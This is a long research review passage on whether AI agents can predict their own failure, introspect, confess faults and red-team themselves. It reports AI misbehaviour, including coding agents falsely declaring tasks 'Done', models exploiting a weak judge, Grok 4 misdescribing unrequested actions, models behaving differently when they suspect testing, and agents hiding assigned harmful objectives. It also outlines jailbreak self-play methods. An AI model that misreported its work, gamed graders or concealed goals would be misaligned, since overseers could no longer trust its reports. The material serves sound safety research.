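Barkan and colleagues' last experiment included reasoning models and used 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After every action, ten models estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made them better at distinguishing those tasks from the ones they would fail. Then their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they were failing too, and they became worse at telling the two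 apart than they had been at the start. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

This drift is the opposite of the growing doubt that Kaddour and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the difference in prompts may matter more. Barkan and colleagues asked an agent how it was doing while it worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked for an assessment of an attempt, including any signs of confusion. In both studies, the direction of the drift depended little on whether the attempt was going to succeed.

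On research tasks, there may be little sign of whether an agent will succeed until the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on questions that took many web searches to answer. The models stated their confidence at each step. Their confidence at the end separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and all measures based on token probabilities scored 0.60 or lower, and after 90% of the steps they were all still below 0.70.

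Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. In one example, the question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and its confidence fell from 70% to 60%. Its confidence was 55% when it combined the clues, then rose to 95% after that search led to Francis L. Bartels. The early figures were about searches that the agent was about to abandon. On BrowseComp, the hardest set of web questions, 87% of attempts included a change of direction, and the average attempt had more than eight.

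On command-line tasks, where an agent changes files as it goes and can't start over as easily, its confidence was informative earlier. For three of the models, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end.

These final scores are far higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 in Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary reviews. The tests used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but a difference in evidence probably explains part of the gap. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read, while an agent looking for a headmaster can check whether the person it found fits every clue, and an agent at a command line can run its program.

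The agents' confidence distinguished successes from failures well, but it was too high. Halfway through the web searches, it averaged 77%, although only 31% of attempts succeeded, and at the end it was still 65%. It was nevertheless useful for deciding when to retry. When an agent finished with confidence below 90%, the researchers had it start again with a note that its last answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, this produced more right answers than having the agent stop and replan whenever its confidence dropped partway through.

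### When an agent declares a task finished

Outside these experiments, coding agents rarely give percentages. They finish with a report, often saying that everything works. In one session described in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to recheck a feature item by item. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature was complete. The developer tried it and immediately got an error, because the database was missing a column the feature needed.

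Agents that run tests can still make this mistake, because a test covers only what its writer thought of. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes into the wrong branch of a project, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". Overstated success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in that study.

Sometimes an agent has evidence that it failed and doesn't act on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examines 300 misses by coding agents. In at least 43, a test that failed in grading had already failed in the agent's own output, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported the failure. A rule that compares test results with the final report could catch such cases, but most of the 300 may have been confident errors.

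Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares agents' final reports with records of what they did. The records contradicted nine reports of completion but none of the 21 reports of failure or only partial success. In one of the nine, Qwen3.6 said its work was complete and validated and its citations were all correct, one round after a judge had reported no matching citations.

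### Training an agent to predict failure

In October 2026, Hathidara tried to train better estimates directly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extends the idea behind Damani and colleagues' reward for honest percentages from single answers to long tasks. At each step, the agent states a confidence $c$ that the whole attempt will succeed. If $Y$ is 1 for an attempt that succeeds and 0 for one that fails, the reward for each stated confidence is

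$$1 - (c - Y)^2.$$

The average score is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success, as with Damani and colleagues' reward. The outcome of the attempt determines the mark for every step, so no one has to decide whether an individual step was right.

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on recorded attempts at two text games, ALFWorld (household chores) and TextWorld, and at WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones.

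| | Stated confidence before training | Stated confidence after training | Step number and reply length alone | Trained confidence with those two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Despite these gains, the trained model did worse on both text games than a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's reply (third column). Successful attempts end when the agent reaches its goal, while failed ones continue, so a step late in an attempt probably belongs to a failure. In a later experiment on ALFWorld, the 20% of attempts that succeeded contained only about 6% of the steps, which implies that failed attempts were roughly four times as long. A model can therefore score well by lowering its confidence as an attempt goes on, without detecting whether the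 attempt is going well.

With the effect of position and length removed, part of the gain remained. The trained model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained model's was close to chance.

Hathidara then trained the agent while it played ALFWorld and evaluated its confidence on only the first three steps of each attempt, where the step number alone does not predict the outcome. AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the exact reward. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. The calibration error over all steps also fell, from 0.42 to 0.12 or less, but Hathidara notes that much of this drop came from the agent learning that most steps belong to failed attempts.

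An agent might give low confidence because it usually fails the task, or because this attempt is going worse than others at the same task. A further comparison separates these two reasons. On ALFWorld, the gain came from the trained agent recognising sooner, often at the first step, which tasks it would fail. It didn't measurably improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main test. On TextWorld, it did improve at this in the first few steps, but not over the attempt as a whole.

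A forecast that a task is too hard can still help in deciding whether to hand it to a person or a stronger model, but not in deciding whether to abandon an attempt that has gone wrong. The results come from small models in simple environments, and Hathidara trained each version on ALFWorld only once, so it is unclear how much similar training would help a frontier coding agent.

### Models that underestimate themselves

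Models can also rate themselves too low. In some quick experiments that Variengien published in December 2026 in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, recent frontier models underestimated their own general capabilities. Part of the test used Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score as the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Without a chat service's usual instructions, models could also identify their family but not their version.

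Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write and run code to test themselves, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released later. Variengien suggests that a model's self-assessment comes largely from its training data, which describe older models, and not from its record of solving hard tasks during reinforcement learning.

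A model can underestimate its general ability and still overestimate its chance of completing a particular task, because the two estimates can draw on different information. To rate its ability on a scale, it has to recall what AI systems can do, and most of what it has read is out of date. To estimate its chance of fixing a program, it can look at how clear the description is and how simple the change seems. The description doesn't include the hidden difficulties that make such tasks hard, so when GPT, Gemini and Claude were too confident about coding tasks, they may have underestimated the difficulty of the tasks more than they overestimated their own ability.

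*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) supports the idea that neither estimate depends much on knowledge of the particular model. It compares models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they do on tests of capability, flattery, discrimination and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task properly). Frontier models' predictions matched the behaviour of smaller models about as well as their own, and were no less accurate when the question left out the model's identity. The models seem to predict what a typical AI assistant would do. Such a prediction could underestimate a new model's overall performance and still overestimate its performance on a difficult task.

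Whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident also depends on the choice of tasks. A model that always estimates a 70% chance of success will look overconfident on a benchmark where it succeeds 30% of the time and underconfident on one where it succeeds 90% of the time. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model lowered its estimates for the harder of two sets of command-line tasks, but by less than its success rate fell. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. As models improve, their overconfidence on a given benchmark could therefore shrink or even turn into underconfidence without their getting any better at predicting their own success.

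Another possibility is that the newest models have become more modest in general. Barkan's and Kaddour's teams mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier, and Variengien tested models about a year newer. *Blind Spots* shows that some models were still overconfident about particular tasks in October 2026, but it doesn't cover the models that underestimated themselves. A direct test would ask one model what share of 100 tasks it expects to solve, then ask for its chance of solving each task separately, and compare both with the results. If the separate chances averaged 70% and the overall forecast was 20%, the model would be giving two incompatible estimates of its success rate.

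## Can a model's reports about itself be trusted?

Anyone can check an agent's forecast of success against the outcome. It is harder to check a model's account of why it gave an answer, or its claim that it followed every instruction. These reports can be false because the model lacks access to the facts, or because training rewarded it for hiding them. Rewarding honesty can't make up for a lack of access, and better access doesn't help if training still rewards hiding the facts more than reporting them.

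### Why a fluent explanation proves little

Confabulation is giving a plausible account of oneself that is not based on the state or process it describes. People do this too, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that research on human self-knowledge has found many cases in which apparent insight rested on shallow cues. A language model is trained on many passages in which people describe their own thinking, so it can write a convincing description of its own without examining anything. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) considered a model's description of the process behind its own "creative" writing and concluded that it was not a valid example of introspection.

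A model may describe itself correctly without having examined itself. For example, it may correctly state that it is a transformer-based language model only because its training included that statement. This example comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025.

One of Lindsey's experiments produced confabulation with a known cause. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced the reply to be "bread". Asked whether it had meant to say that, the model called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but inserted a pattern that represents bread into the model's internal activity before the forced reply. The model now said it had meant the word and made up a reason why bread had come to mind, though it soon backed away from the reason as too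 strange. In a second example, the made-up reason was more plausible, and the model stood by it.

The explanations were false, since the researcher had chosen the words. But the change of answer is also evidence that the model had some access to its earlier internal activity. The text was the same both times, so the model's judgement about whether it had meant the word must have depended on that activity. Adding the pattern after the forced reply had no similar effect.

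### Comparing a model with an outside observer

If a model has special access to itself, it should know things about itself that an equally informed outsider doesn't. *Looking Inward* (2024) tested this by training a model on facts about its own behaviour and then having it predict its responses in new situations. The model predicted its responses better than a second model trained on the same facts about the first. Singh and colleagues accept this as a sign of special access, but note that the model might be working out what it would say, which doesn't require it to monitor its own state.

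Other comparisons have found no sign that models have special access to their own workings. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgements matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey calls the evidence for special access mixed, but *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have special access to how they tend to respond.

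Some apparent successes at self-report can be matched by a system with no access to the model's activations. Earlier researchers had computed labels for sentences from a model's own activations, shown the model some labelled examples and asked it to label more. It did well, which seemed to show that it could access its activations. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers only on the initial numerical codes for the words, before the model had processed them, and these classifiers did as well or better. The labels had followed the content of the sentences, so the model could have inferred them by reading. When Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the meaning, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label.

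Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter standard for introspection. A process counts only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested models on their own temperature, the setting that controls how random each word choice is. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one. A reader who sees erratic text can guess that the temperature is high, and a model that makes the same guess from its own text has no advantage over that reader.

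### How concept injection works

To know whether a report about an internal state is accurate, a researcher has to know what the state is. Concept injection gets around this by creating the state. The researcher first finds a pattern for a word such as "bread". The model reads "Tell me about bread", and software records its activations in one layer just before it replies. Subtracting the average of the activations for other words leaves what is particular to bread:

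$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}.$$

The prompt for the test tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. As the model reads this question and writes its reply, the software adds the pattern to the activations $h$ at the chosen layer,

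$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. On control trials it adds nothing. This is much the same operation that Tsui used to shift a model's activations towards those for a user's message, but here the model has to report the change.

The reply counts as a success only if the model reports noticing something before it mentions the concept. Otherwise it could write about bread and then infer from that text that someone had interfered. In one success, Lindsey injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported what seemed to be an injected thought about loudness or shouting.

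Lindsey tested nine released Claude models with 50 words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, noticing and naming the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. When the prompt didn't explain the set-up and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

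A model pushed towards talking about bread by an injected pattern might say it has detected a thought only because that lets it mention bread. To test this, Lindsey used a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept if it had detected nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Injecting the patterns before unrelated questions whose answer is "no" also didn't produce more "yes" answers.

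Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that the experimental setting is unnatural. The models may have confabulated much of what they wrote after naming a concept, such as that the thought felt "overly intense" or stirred an emotion. Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness also requires the model to register internally that it has the thought before saying so, but the experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

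### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Noticing an injected concept and naming it may be separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models detected injections far more often than they correctly named the concept, and neither gave a false alarm in the control trials.

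The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses that named a specific concept, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant, everyday things. If the models could read the content of the injected pattern, their mistakes should at least have been related to it.

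The models sometimes named the concept correctly, apparently because the injected pattern was still making the word more likely as they wrote. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply, while correct ones often came later, after about 43 words for one of the later injection layers. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected the change about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then mostly guess what it is, much as people, on some psychological accounts, sense a change in themselves and make up the reason.

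*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that detecting an injected concept and naming it depend on largely separate parts of Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model. When someone asks the model whether it detects a thought, a group of features in the later layers pushes it to answer "No" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to the disturbance from the injection and suppress this default. Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the model in later layers. Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude, where a familiar name can switch off a default "can't answer" circuit.

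The table gives results from both studies as percentages. For the first two models, each figure is from the layer where it was highest, so the detection and naming figures may come from different layers.

| Model | Detects an injection | Detects and names it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9 | 13.9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7 | 12.9 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal weakened | 63.8 | 24.1 | 7.3 |

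For the last row, the researchers removed a direction in the model's activations that is linked to refusing requests. Post-training teaches many models to deny having thoughts, and this habit seems to hide much of what Gemma can detect. But post-training also seems to create the ability to detect thoughts. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, training on good examples alone was not enough, and false alarms fell to about zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

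### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

A model can also carry information about an injection while answering that there was none. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a stricter version of the method. They injected a concept only while the model processed a prewritten first exchange, then removed it and asked the model about it. The model could not infer the injection from strange wording, because the text was prewritten, and the injection was no longer active when the model answered. Any trace had to come from the stored results of processing the earlier text.

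The researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the model's next word. With no background information, injection raised it only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so the model would almost always answer "no" in a chat. They then added a document that explained how information from earlier internal states can reach later ones and quoted the summary of Lindsey's findings. With this document, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. The researchers also measured the leaning towards "yes" at each layer, which was strong a few layers before the end and then dropped sharply.

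The model was asked to pick the injected concept from a list of nine, and it did well on some concepts and failed completely on others. With the best prompt, readings from a layer near the end identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. The concept was in fact easiest to read off under a prompt where the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance.

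The results also depend heavily on wording. Asking vaguely whether some concept "seems particularly salient" gave 68% accuracy with no document and 84% after a passage of meaningless filler. A false explanation, that the researchers had retrained the model, worked about as well as the true one. For Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document instead lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A "no" from a model is therefore weak evidence that it carries no trace of an event, and no single prompt reliably reveals the trace in every model.

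### Does injection merely disturb the output?

Perhaps the models detect nothing, and the injection just makes "yes" more likely. Lindsey's control questions were meant to rule this out, but *Introspection or entropy?*, an analysis of 14 open models, argues that they are too easy to pass. Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 20 on every question. If the probability of "yes" was 20%, it rises to 83%. If it was 0.1%, as it might be for "Is the Earth flat?", it rises to only about 2%. The model still answers "no" to the control question nearly every time, even though the injection raised the odds of "yes" by the same factor.

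The analysis therefore compares shifts in the log-odds, $\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$, which treat both cases alike. On average, injection shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts no more than it shifted answers to factual questions. Individual models varied widely in both directions, and some did show a real advantage for the question about thoughts. In a second test, the prompt asked about a thought of "oceans" while the injected concept was either oceans or something unrelated, such as "masquerades". The models leaned towards "yes" about equally with either concept. On this account, the disturbance makes a confident "no" less certain, and once the model has said "yes", the injected pattern makes the concept's name the most likely next word.

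In a reply under the article, one of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* pointed out that the injection in these tests was still active while the models wrote their answers. In the stricter version, the injection had ended by then, so it could not directly push the right word into the reply. This answers the second half of the explanation better than the first, because a disturbance can also leave lasting uncertainty. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' controls, injection shifted the model's answers to some factual questions it finds confusing by up to 25.8 percentage points.

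*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's apparent accuracy of up to 97.3% at detecting injected thoughts came entirely from a general shift towards answering "yes". The strongest injection raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.19 when the question was about an injected thought and by 3.22 when it was about a plain falsehood. But when the researchers injected a pattern into one of ten sentences, the model identified the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, which a shift towards "yes" can't explain. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy compared with 50% by chance. This ability was limited to injections in early layers, though, and it might require only that a disturbed sentence attracts more of the model's attention.

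Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from other irregularities. They added trials with no injection in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed the ordinary test, but they often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama's choices were close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models' success on the ordinary test may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. Singh and colleagues conclude that this test can't establish that the models introspect, but not that the models lack introspection.

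### The dispute at the end of 2026

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reviews a year of these results and reruns existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the findings "fairly messy". Other factors, including models' learned denial of having mental states, can explain much of what looks like introspection, and Shiller thinks they generally undermine the case for it. The most promising candidates for introspection are models whose internals outsiders can't test. Since similar behaviour in open models has simpler explanations, Shiller puts the burden of proof on researchers inside the companies to show that their models are different.

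The evidence for a real but limited ability comes from results that a general bias towards answering "yes" doesn't explain. Lederman and Mahowald tested for this bias with unusually demanding controls. At one setting, the injected Qwen model said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. But at some layers it reported its own injection clearly more often than it made any of these false claims, and the researchers tentatively conclude that open models can introspect.

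In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and injected the difference between them into the model, first in one direction and then in the other. Both versions triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs. If detection came from a single direction that pushes towards "yes", reversing the pattern should have pushed towards "no", so Gemma seems to respond partly to the size of a disturbance, whatever its direction.

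Singh and colleagues would reply that even a reliable detector may not be introspective. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a limit, without representing anything about itself. Part of the disagreement is about what "introspective" should mean. On the narrower question of access, there is fairly good evidence that some models can crudely detect that their activations were altered, but only weak evidence that they can identify the alteration.

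Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss most confident errors, because it responds to states that don't fit the rest of the conversation. Injection creates such a state, but a false date that the model learned in training does not.

### Confessions

A model that can detect its own fault also needs an incentive to report it, but ordinary reinforcement learning often rewards hiding it. If one judge scores the whole reply, an answer that hides a shortcut can score higher than one that mentions it. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) proposes requesting and rewarding the admission separately from the answer.

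The model first answers as usual and receives its reward. It is then asked for a confession, a report on how well the answer followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Unlike in DeepSeek's training for mathematical proofs, the two rewards are never added together, so a model can cheat on the task, admit it, and still get full marks for the confession.

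Suppose a user asks for a story of exactly 500 words, and the model knowingly writes 430 but says there are 500. If the judge of the story doesn't count the words, the false claim may pass. Repeating it in the confession can't raise the reward for the story, which is already settled, and could lose the model the reward for honesty. Lying is also harder, because the model would have to defend a count that anyone can check, whereas to confess honestly it only has to say that the story is 70 words short. The method depends on admitting a fault being the easier way to a high score.

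OpenAI tested the idea with a judge weak enough for the model to fool. The model learned to write answers that exploited the judge's mistakes, but its confessions still reported this honestly. The result supports the argument, but it can't show that confessions would stay honest if lying became the easier way to satisfy the judge.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to confess and tried it on tasks designed to provoke faults such as made-up facts, broken instructions and reward hacking. On average, the model both failed to comply and did not confess in 4.4% of all cases. This is not the share of failures that it kept quiet about, which also depends on how often it failed:

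$$P(\text{no confession} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{P(\text{failure and no confession})}{P(\text{failure})}.$$

The 4.4% is the share of all cases in which the model failed and did not confess. It would mean that 10% of failures went unconfessed if the model failed in 44% of cases, but 44% of failures if it failed in only 10% of cases. Someone who relies on confessions to find faults needs to know the share of failures that go unconfessed, which is always higher than 4.4% unless every case is a failure.

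The model often confessed when it had misbehaved, and training improved this only modestly. When it failed to confess, the cause was usually confusion rather than an attempt to deceive. In the story example, a model that had miscounted would honestly report 500 words. A reward for honesty can't correct that, because the model is already reporting what its own check shows. The researchers therefore warn that confessions may not reveal unknown unknowns. Confessions don't prevent faults, but they give a user or a monitoring program a chance to act on them.

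### Learning to admit small mistakes

A model that learns to admit faults in harmless cases can also admit them in serious ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Chloe Li, Phuong and Tan trained models on simple factual conversations. In some of these, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted it when asked. They then tested the models as agents that had to carry out a user's task while secretly pursuing a harmful objective the researchers had assigned.

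When the researchers questioned the agents afterwards, the trained models were much more likely to admit the hidden objective, even under strong pressure to keep it secret. The researchers scored the questioning with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both undetected hidden objectives and false accusations. The score reached 0.98 with the trained models and was 0 with the untrained models, which lied. Training on small factual errors had thus changed how the models answered questions about hidden objectives, which they had never practised admitting.

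Access was not a problem for these agents, because the secret objective was in their instructions and they only had to repeat it. Similarly, the factual training taught models to admit errors but not to find them. A model that had picked up a harmful tendency during training, and had no instructions describing it, would be a harder test of both access and honesty.

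## Can models find their own weaknesses by testing themselves?

A model can only report faults it is able to describe. Finding others requires testing it on many different inputs to see which ones it handles badly. In computer security, a red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weak points. In self-red-teaming, a model does the same by searching for inputs that make it, or a copy of it, fail.

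To search for weaknesses, one copy of the model, the tester, writes an input, which may be a single request or an invented situation. Another copy, the target, responds without being told what the tester is trying to provoke. A judge, usually a separate model, compares the response with a description of what counts as a failure. Developers use the failures to write further tests or to train the target, then repeat the process.

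Unlike a model reviewing its own answer, the target doesn't have to notice its own error. The tester only has to write an input that causes a failure, and the judge has to recognise the failure. A coding agent given a bug-hunting prompt searches one finished piece of work, but this testing loop can try inputs that no user has sent yet.

### From human testers to written principles

People searched for models' weaknesses by hand before models did. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. Models trained with human feedback were harder to break the larger they were, while the other kinds showed no trend with size. Human testers therefore need more attempts to find each failure as such models improve, which is one reason to automate the search.

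*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write the test questions. The researchers trained some of these testers with reinforcement learning, using a classifier's score as the reward. They also measured how varied the questions were. Variety matters because a tester rewarded for every failure it triggers can earn high rewards by repeating one kind.

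*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, also used the model as the judge. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers, and its choices replace human labels of which answer is less harmful. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model at least as highly as models trained on human labels. Revisions were also less harmful when the model wrote a critique first.

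Self-criticism had mostly failed on mathematics but succeeded here, probably because a harmful reply is easier to recognise than a subtle mistake in a calculation. The principle also gives the model a human-written standard that wasn't in the original request. Self-Refine's revisions similarly benefited from instructions missing from the first prompt. However, the model looks only for faults that the principles cover.

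### Training a model against itself

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both tester and target. The tester starts from one of 26,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. It rewrites a harmful prompt to hide its purpose and a harmless one to look suspicious. Both sides reason privately before they write. A judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

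The target earns a reward for avoiding harmful replies, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The tester's reward is the opposite of the target's. Without the harmless requests, the target could win every round by refusing everything. The tester also loses reward if it rewrites a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse.

The researchers prove that the target is safe if a simplified version of this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The target can always refuse a request for a reward of zero, while a harmful reply earns less than zero. If some request led to a harmful reply, the tester would send it and the target would gain by refusing instead, so the game would not be in equilibrium. But real training doesn't reach an exact equilibrium, and "safe" in the proof means only that the judge scores the reply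 as safe.

The table shows results before and after training, as percentages. The outside attacker is a separate system that plans an attack over several turns of conversation.

| Model | Disguised harmful requests that worked | Outside attacks that worked | Suspicious-looking harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 88 → 62 | 0.8 → 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 88 → 80 | 0.8 → 2.1 |
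| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 76 → 66 | 0.8 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | not reported | 1.6 → 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety training removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | not reported | 0.8 → 19.4 |

The last column shows the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model refused. It rose by only a few percentage points for the four ordinary models, and on another set of harmless requests it fell slightly for all four. The model without safety training learned to refuse nearly a fifth of the suspicious-looking harmless requests.

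Self-play also did better than training on a fixed set of attacks, after which 50.5% of disguised requests still worked on the 14-billion-parameter model. The gains appeared with other judges too, so the models hadn't just learned to score well with the judge used in training. However, self-play gave the 14-billion-parameter model only modest protection against the outside attacker, which was built differently and still succeeded two times in three.

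### Auditing behaviour over a whole conversation

Some faults, such as a model misreporting what it did, appear only over a longer exchange. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for such faults. Someone writes a "seed instruction" describing a situation. An auditor model then acts it out, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the model being tested uses, and a judge model scores the conversation. The original announcement, *Petri*, reports that tests of 14 frontier models with 111 seed instructions brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with misuse.

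Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, ran each seed once, producing 362 conversations per target. Three judges from different companies scored every conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 showed a pattern of taking actions that nobody had requested and then misdescribing them when questioned.

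Many models can tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. To make its tests harder to recognize, Anthropic rewrote the seeds to be more realistic and added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite anything implausible before the target sees it. For Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which targets mentioned being in a test by a median of 47.3%. The new seeds alone cut it by 21.7% and the classifier alone by 37.2%. These figures cover only suspicions the models wrote down, and Anthropic doesn't yet know how much unwritten ones fell.

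Making the scenarios more realistic also made the scores harder to interpret. In the rewritten scenarios, the opportunity to misbehave came later and among more ordinary material, and some target models never noticed it. Several models then scored lower on taking unrequested action. Those scores might suggest that the models had become more restrained, but in some conversations they had missed the opportunity to misbehave.

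The classifier sometimes flags acceptable messages and misses implausible ones, but Anthropic gives no rate for either error, or for false alarms by the judges. Even a low false-alarm rate would matter when real failures are rare. Suppose 2 of the 362 conversations contain a real failure, and a judge flags both along with 5% of the other 360. The judge then raises 18 false alarms, so nine out of ten of its flags are wrong. Someone has to read the flagged conversations before treating the count as a measure of the model.

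Petri 3.0 lets users adjust the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the instructions and software that a model has in actual use. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results don't depend on a company that sells models.

### How many tests are enough?

A test can't reveal a failure that the tester never tries to provoke. If the tester proposes a certain kind of failure with probability $q$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it misses that kind in $n$ tries is

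$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-q)^n.$$

| Chance of proposing it on one try ($q$) | Chance of missing it in 1,000 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of proposing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 0.00001 | 99% | about 300,000 |

These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the target fails whenever the tester proposes the right kind of input, and that the judge always notices. If the target fails on a share $f$ of such inputs and the judge recognises a share $s$ of the failures, the chance of missing the problem becomes

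$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-qfs)^n.$$

With $q$ at 0.001 and both $f$ and $s$ at one half, 1,000 tries miss the problem 78% of the time instead of 37%. If the judge never counts the behaviour as a failure, $s$ is zero and no number of tries will find the problem.

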